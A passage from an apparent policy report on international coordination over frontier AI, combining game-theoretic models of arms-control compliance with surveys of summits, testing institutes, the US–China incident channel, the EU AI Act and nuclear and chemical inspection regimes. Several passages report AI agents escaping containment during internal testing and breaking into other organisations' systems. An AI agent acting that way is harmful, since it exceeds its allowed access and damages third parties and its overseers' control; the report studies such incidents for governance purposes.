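The same is true in the AI example. Suppose the two states agree on a much weaker limit, so that mutual restraint is worth 2 to each and racing alone is worth only 2.2. When d is 0.9, a 2 per cent chance of detection per quarter is enough to sustain the agreement. The states would have an excellent compliance record but would gain only half as much as under the stricter limit.

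The arms control record largely fits this argument. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at its existing level, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The later START treaty fits less well, because it cut warheads by about 40 per cent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system whose behaviour the treaty would have changed no longer existed.

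The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which some consider the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, had the worst compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. Better intelligence would not have been enough, because detecting violations deters them only if the government that detects them is willing to act.

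Oil tankers provide a more encouraging precedent. From 1954 to 1978 an international limit on dumping oil at sea had little effect, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect without a world authority to hold the ships. The case suggests that an AI agreement would be easier to enforce if it regulated equipment, such as chips and data centres, instead of what developers do with it.

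Downs and colleagues admit that they cannot observe governments' payoffs directly, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have brought about more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But their main point is hard to dispute for frontier AI. A treaty that required developers to do only what they already planned would need little enforcement and would achieve little. A limit that held back next year's models would require deep cooperation, and the record of shallow treaties is almost no evidence of whether states would keep it.

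Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, which would not require a world government. Dai, a political scientist, concludes from their work that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some American-Soviet arms agreements, even though the treaties had no formal enforcement clauses.

### Threats that the victim would rather withdraw

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why a cheater might not believe a threat to race permanently. Once the race resumes, each state gets a payoff of 1 per quarter, and both could return to 3 by restarting the agreement. Governments that can negotiate will be tempted to do so, and a state that foresees this has less reason not to cheat.

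A believable punishment must therefore leave the victim better off than forgiveness would. Barrett uses the Getting-Even strategy, in which the cheater returns to restraint while the victim races for as many periods as the cheater did. In the AI example, the cheater would get 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it would gain nothing by cheating if d were at least two-thirds. The victim would get 5 while punishing the cheater, so it would have no reason to forgive.

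For frontier AI, the remedy would let the victim compensate itself by training above the threshold, which both states had considered too dangerous. Restricting the violator's trade or access to chips would avoid this danger. Barrett notes that threatening trade sanctions can sometimes sustain cooperation when threatening to abandon the common effort cannot.

Barrett also separates breaking a treaty from never joining it, which he thinks Downs and colleagues conflate. International law obliges states to keep the treaties they have joined, but nothing obliges them to join. To see how the number of countries matters, let g be what each country gains when one more country restrains itself, and let c be what restraint costs the country that practises it. In the simplest version of Barrett's model, full cooperation can survive among at most

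1 + c / g

countries. If c is 4 and g is 3, the limit is two. Should five countries face those payoffs, two would cooperate and three would enjoy the results for free. If c is 149 and g is 1, as many as 150 countries can cooperate, but each of them bears a cost of 149 to end up only 1 better off. In a large group where everyone gains a lot, the other members would lose too much by suspending the whole agreement to punish one cheat, so the threat is empty. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

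A universal treaty that depends on every member's restraint would be hard to sustain, but frontier training does not yet involve that many countries. The United States and China hold at least 90 per cent of the known large-scale computing power, and in Barrett's model two sufficiently patient countries can always sustain full cooperation. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a real success among four countries, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty. The countries in Barrett's model are all identical, unlike real ones, so its exact limits do not carry over to AI. Even so, each additional state that became able to train frontier models would make the agreement harder to sustain.

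### Lasting leads and false alarms

In the example, a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the rival responds. That may be wrong for AI, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and a head start could grow instead of closing. Let q be the chance that a single quarter's head start becomes permanent, so that the cheater gets 5 for ever. Even if the rival always notices after one quarter, restraint now requires

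d(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

When d is 0.9, the agreement fails once q exceeds about 0.44. If q is 0.5 or more, it fails however patient the states are.

Scholars disagree about how long such a lead would last. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) describes Toby Ord's argument from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite extreme secrecy, and Ord infers that rival AI teams would also stay close behind a leader. This is a good reason to expect ideas to leak, but a state that steals a training method still needs the chips to use it.

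States could also punish a cheater before it takes the lead. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would deter any bid for dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. The threat works only if states detect the attempt in time, and a government that misread the signs could attack an innocent rival.

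Mistakes can also destroy an agreement whose only punishment is more racing. Suppose that each quarter brings a 5 per cent chance that someone raises a false alarm and the race resumes for good. The agreement then has a 36 per cent chance of lasting five years, even if nobody ever cheats. It also deters less, because honest states have a shorter future of cooperation to lose. If f is the chance of a false alarm, the detection requirement becomes

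p ≥ (1 − d) / d + 2f,

so with d at 0.9 the necessary chance of catching a real cheat rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

Milder punishments help. When d is 0.9 and the rival always notices after one quarter, two quarters of racing are enough to make cheating unprofitable, and the states can then return to restraint. They can also investigate before they punish, as the United States did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. But a long investigation is tolerable only if the suspect cannot win in the meantime, and that radar would not have decided the Cold War. Governments that believe a few months' lead in AI could be decisive will allow little time for checking, even though that is when a mistake would do the most harm. An inspectorate that both rivals trusted could be valuable if it could clear an innocent state quickly, even if it caught no more cheats than their own spies.

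### Racing out of fear

Both states in the example would like to cheat if they could get away with it. Some races have a different cause. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, because the winner might lose control of the model it rushed to build. Each state would now prefer restraint if it were sure the other would do the same, since 3 is more than 2. It would still race if it expected the other to race, since 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

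Here the states need confidence in each other more than they need threats. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 86 per cent. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited costs them little and when each expects the other to cooperate. In an assurance game, a state has a selfish reason to let its rival inspect its data centres, because its own safety depends on the rival believing that the state is holding back.

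Which of these games the United States and China are in depends on what their leaders believe about the danger. A leader who shares Bengio's view that the risks are real and imminent would see little point in winning alone, while one who agrees with Kratsios that the worst risks are speculative would want to win. If the two governments disagreed, the more worried one would need only reassurance that the other would comply, but the less worried one would keep the agreement only if it feared the response to cheating.

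Better safety research could make agreement harder. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the example, a government that came to see racing as safer would expect a higher payoff from racing alone, which could turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

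A threat to race may not deter a government that is confident of winning. If mutual racing were worth 4 to the United States and mutual restraint only 3, a Chinese threat to race would not deter it. Trump's claim that his country leads China "by a lot" suggests that he sees the contest roughly this way. The leading state might still propose an agreement that froze its advantage, but its rival would have little reason to accept. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other.

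Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a multilateral AI agreement will have a similar basis until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Baker and colleagues think a shock could bring the powers together sooner, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Their examples are a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss, and clear experimental evidence of severe danger. The intrusions of 2026 were at least a warning of that kind, but Kratsios told the Security Council afterwards that worries about control were no reason to pause.

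## What has coordination without a global body produced so far?

Kratsios rejected a new global structure but accepted that governments should share best practices. Governments and developers have tried a good deal of coordination since 2023. The Center on International Cooperation sorts current efforts by scale, from groups of like-minded states, to the limited arrangement between the United States and China, to the UN bodies open to everyone. Company pledges also count as coordination, as do laws that one jurisdiction applies to foreign developers. Most of these arrangements are voluntary.

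| Arrangement | Who has accepted duties | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges at AI summits | Companies that sign | Researchers, journalists and politicians, unofficially | Bad publicity |
| Network of government testing institutes | Member institutes, which agree to cooperate | Institutes test models if developers let them | No penalty |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Readers of the published answers | No penalty |
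| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Each government, using its own intelligence | Nothing announced |
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU | European Commission | Fines, or loss of access to the EU market |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Auditors that the companies hire | No legal penalty under the accord |

### Summits and company pledges

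Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They accepted no specific duties but backed a joint review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. The review's interim report came out in May 2024, two years before the UN panel's first report.

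Companies promised more at the Seoul summit, also in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

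The promise to publish had some effect. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in 2025, though Zhipu AI was not one of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened, so for them this part of the pledge was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and the pledge very likely had something to do with it.

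The promise to stop has held up worse. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes fit the logic of the race between two states, in which neither wants to hold back alone. They also weaken the argument that developers can slow down without common rules, at least when they doubt their competitors will too.

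The summits had no secretariat or tribunal that could decide whether a company had broken its promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety document until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute went no further.

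Later summits included more countries but required less of them on safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies at New Delhi pledged to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, which is useful but would not limit any training run.

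### Government testers

Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the American and British institutes had removed "safety" from their own names.

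The network's members ran joint tests to make their methods comparable, not to decide whether any model was safe enough to release. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same kinds of questions to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared results. Small differences in method changed the scores. The second tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The third, in 2025, covered agents and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

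An agreement that limited dangerous capabilities would need testers in different countries to get consistent results. If American and Chinese testers got different scores from the same model, they could argue for months about whether a developer had exceeded the limit. The network's ten institutes have made some progress on this problem among friendly governments, but they have not had to deal with a tester who wants to find that a rival's model breaks the rules.

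Individual institutes have changed what developers do. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of whatever the agent could access during a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to fixes.

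These fixes are the best evidence that a voluntary arrangement has made frontier models safer. But developers decide which models to hand over and when. The agent that entered Australia's health statistics system did so during internal training and evaluation in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An institute that receives a model shortly before release can do little about incidents at that earlier stage.

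### Company reports and news reports

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct that recommends eleven actions to developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

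The questionnaire lets outsiders compare companies' descriptions of their practices, and a false answer could embarrass a company later. There is little evidence that it has changed anyone's behavior. A developer can truthfully describe an excellent incident procedure and still fail to follow it when an incident occurs.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which the UN panel drew on for its July report. The monitor covers incidents reported by media around the world. This is a sensible way to study deepfakes or faulty chatbots, because the people they harm can go to the press. It works badly for intrusions that only the developer knows about, and it could not record the Australian intrusion while no journalist knew of it.

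### What the US–China channel covers

The most important new arrangement came out of trade talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News (2026). US and Chinese officials had also met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

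On 24 September President Trump publicly wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China felt the same. Within two days the US and Chinese governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Even so, Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

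The published U.S. and Chinese commitments are only a few sentences long. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly. The White House version refers to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI incidents" and "in November". Neither version defines an incident. EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

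The definition matters a great deal. Consider three cases:

- An American developer's agent breaks into another American company, as happened to Hugging Face. If the channel covers only threats to the other country's security, Washington might not have to report this. If it covers any loss of control, it would.
- An American agent breaks into a Chinese power company. This would count on almost any definition, and it is the case where a fast warning could do the most good.
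- An American agent breaks into an Australian government database. Washington might tell Beijing, but the channel gives Australia no right to hear anything.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out a fuller agenda. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what to do if one side failed to report. The post cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the governments planned to discuss concrete issues in November because they had so little time in September. The Chinese side had aired this agenda, but the United States had not agreed to it.

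Even the thin version could be useful. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A call from Washington explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation. In the race between two states, if a channel cut the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent a quarter to 2.5 per cent, the chance of detecting cheating required to sustain the agreement would fall from 0.21 to about 0.16, with d still at 0.9.

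The channel would not expose a government that wanted to hide something, because each side reports on itself. Each government also depends on its own developers to tell it about incidents. Regular dialogue might build the habit of reporting, but it would not let either government see what is happening in the other's data centres.

### The November dialogue

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The Chinese summary of the September agreement listed neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

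Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He called the agreement a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention a military pledge, the dialogue or the incident channel.

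The pledge would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because a rival watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

Neither government appears to have announced that a session of the dialogue took place in November, and there is no published decision from one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described the meeting as due that month. Gilad Abiri thinks the incident channel is a good first step but wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert comes only after something has gone wrong.

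Trump may not be interested. In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that cooperation could begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hinder even those.

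### The European Union's reach

The EU can impose duties on American and Chinese developers because they want European customers. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-day training run with 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would use 35 times that much. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

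The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. No other arrangement in the table lets a public authority punish a foreign developer.

The EU has also answered some questions that the US–China channel leaves open. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a company has two days to make an initial report after an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

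The first big test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after they disclosed intrusions by their agents. The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models.

The case could fail because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on sale there, but not the test in which an earlier version broke out. The Commission could still examine whether the companies managed the risks of the models they sold. That would be a weaker case, and the kind of event that led the Security Council to meet in September would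 remain unregulated.

### The White House accord

The US government prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with American companies, and on 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

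The companies will thus choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards they have to meet. This may be harmless, since hiring an auditor takes time and the main work will come later. But an auditor needs a standard and some independence from the company that pays for the audit. It will be clearer in February whether the accord provides either, and it is too early to look for changed behaviour.

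The accord improves on the Seoul pledges in one way, because a government with power over the companies has set deadlines and will notice if someone misses them. In June, that government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline, which showed that it can act quickly against a developer on its own territory. Foreign governments may find this less reassuring, because they have no say in when Washington uses that power and can use an auditor's report only if someone shares it with them.

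### Coalitions of like-minded states

Many governments have also joined coalitions of like-minded states, including those behind the Paris Call for AI Security and the American declaration on partnership with American firms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit which models a state can train, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

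China launched its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies would not dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", an apparent reference to American controls on chip exports.

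China's pitch for the organisation is mainly about sharing benefits. Nothing in it would let Pakistan or any other member inspect a Chinese training run. Members might still benefit if the organisation brings them models and computing power they could not otherwise afford. After five months, it is unclear whether the organisation has delivered any.

Some sharing happens without any organisation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They fought off the attack with an open-weight model from China instead. Clément Delangue described this to the Security Council as an argument for open models. The argument is fair, though attackers can download the same models.

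The United States and China both take part in very few of these arrangements. Both governments signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which imposed no specific duties, and both agreed to the incident channel, which so far imposes only an undefined duty. Companies from the two countries have occasionally promised more than their governments have, as Zhipu AI and its American competitors did in Seoul.

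### Jobs that nobody is doing

Scientific assessment is the most advanced of the five jobs an international body could do. Bengio's review and the UN panel both do it, but they depend on what developers choose to disclose. Several groups are working on testing standards. Compute thresholds differ between jurisdictions, and no international agreement sets one. Benefit-sharing depends largely on what companies and the two leading states decide to offer.

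Nobody verifies what states do with frontier AI. Governments have not agreed on any limit for frontier training, so there is no common rule to check, and no arrangement gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's data centres. The European Commission can demand information about a model on sale in Europe, but it cannot count chips in Texas or Inner Mongolia. It has no authority over a developer that never sells in Europe, or over a military laboratory anywhere.

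No arrangement obliges a developer or its government to promptly warn a victim in a third country. Australia needed such a warning in June. European law may require a report to European authorities, and the US–China channel may one day carry a message between Washington and Beijing, but a hospital in Kenya, for example, would get a warning only if someone chose to send one.

Enforcement currently applies only to companies. The EU can fine OpenAI, and the US government can take an Anthropic model offline, but neither can penalise the other, or China's government, because they have no common rule on frontier AI to enforce. Outside supervision is weakest while a developer is still training a model and testing it internally, which is when the agents escaped in 2026.

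## How well have international monitoring regimes worked for other dangerous technologies?

There are no limits on frontier AI to verify yet, but international monitors have decades of experience with other dangerous technologies. Their records show how often they caught cheating and what happened afterwards. Two of the six regimes in the table have a standing agency with inspectors: the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The other four have no inspectorate or use a looser arrangement.

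| Regime | What monitors check | What they detected | What they missed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared nuclear material and, in most states, other sites | North Korea's false plutonium declaration | Iraq's secret enrichment before 1991 | Sanctions, temporary deals, air strikes |
| OPCW | Destruction of declared chemical weapons; chemical plants | Gaps in Syria's declaration | The weapons behind those gaps, until 2026 | Syria lost its vote; Russia blocked more |
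| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nothing | A vast Soviet programme | Private pressure, then a Russian admission |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties | Missiles, launchers and warheads | A banned Russian cruise missile, through US intelligence | No large breach that is publicly known | US withdrawal from one treaty |
| Test-ban network | Shock waves, sound and radioactivity | All six North Korean tests | Possibly very small explosions | UN sanctions |
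| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering, and their effect | Weak controls in over 100 jurisdictions | Most of the laundered money | Reforms in most listed jurisdictions |

### Iraq and the limits of checking declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, these checks are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Each plant lists its uranium and plutonium, inspectors measure what is there, and the agency looks for discrepancies.

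Iraq passed these audits throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at places the inspectors never saw. The agency discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to open its sites. Even then, a defector had to tell the Americans what kind of equipment to look for. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

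The inspectors had measured the fuel correctly, but in practice they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA's board closed much of this gap in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to other locations at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

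The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared. The agency has no particular suspicion of most of those 61, and its evaluations take years. Still, more than three decades after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, it could give full assurance for only two-fifths of the states it monitors.

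### North Korea: a quick discovery and no remedy

The new techniques worked quickly in North Korea. In 1992 its government told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times over three years. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider.

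A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of that year, announced its withdrawal from the NPT a few weeks later, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists "enhanced readiness" to return to North Korea among the agency's goals.

The IAEA played a smaller part in exposing the Libyan and Syrian programmes. Intelligence services uncovered Libya's secret purchases of enrichment equipment in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that inspectors had never seen. The agency's successes are harder to count, because a government that gave up on a bomb for fear of discovery would be unlikely to say so. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Inspections deserve some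 of the credit, as do American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

### Iran up to 2026

The discovery that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities led to action that worked for a time. An Iranian opposition group revealed the construction in 2002. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), which tests the agency as a model for AI, recounts what followed. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, and the resulting sanctions led to negotiations. Under the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted extensive inspections and strict limits, including a cap of 202.8 kilograms on its enriched uranium.

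The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new facilities. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, almost 50 times the deal's limit. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that amount.

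On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation by law. The inspectors had known the size of the most dangerous stockpile almost to the kilogram, but they no longer knew where it was. Satellite pictures showed vehicles near the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what was inside.

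The bombing also prevented the first inspection of a new enrichment plant in Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

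Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. France, Germany, the UK and the US noted in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), that the Security Council had reimposed six resolutions restricting Iran's nuclear programme. In a June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's board regretted that Iran had remedied nothing in a year. The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but did not set a date for the board to send the Council its formal report on the breach. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the agency inspected only one site in Iran in the following autumn quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

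In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but the country was still bombed. He supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it could not settle such a conflict by itself. He finds it plausible that the 2025 crisis would not have happened if the nuclear deal had survived.

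The bombing suggests a problem with "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the proposal that states threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure. If a state carried out that threat against a monitored data centre, inspectors could lose track of the surviving chips and any copies of the model.

### Chemical weapons: what states declared and what they hid

The OPCW has overseen more disarmament than any other agency. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The IAEA inspects little in the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, so the OPCW is the better precedent for international inspections inside the military sites of rival great powers.

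However, the inspectors had counted only what governments declared. In 2018, a year after Russia completed its declared destruction, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility and denied having a Novichok programme. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed.

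Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. It also declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. From 2014 the OPCW repeatedly said it could not confirm the declaration, and its investigators later blamed Syrian forces for several more attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

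The inspectors' suspicions were right, but they could prove it only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that an OPCW team sent in May 2026 found hidden munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syrian teams working with the inspectors located more than 70 rockets and bombs, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*.

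Progress has been quicker since then. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). A first missile was destroyed in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

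The convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects another party is hiding weapons. Wasil puts the notice at 12 hours. No government has requested one. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a retaliatory request. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some governments, but it did not persuade Assad's government to give up its remaining weapons. It would have been a more credible threat if any government had ever requested an inspection.

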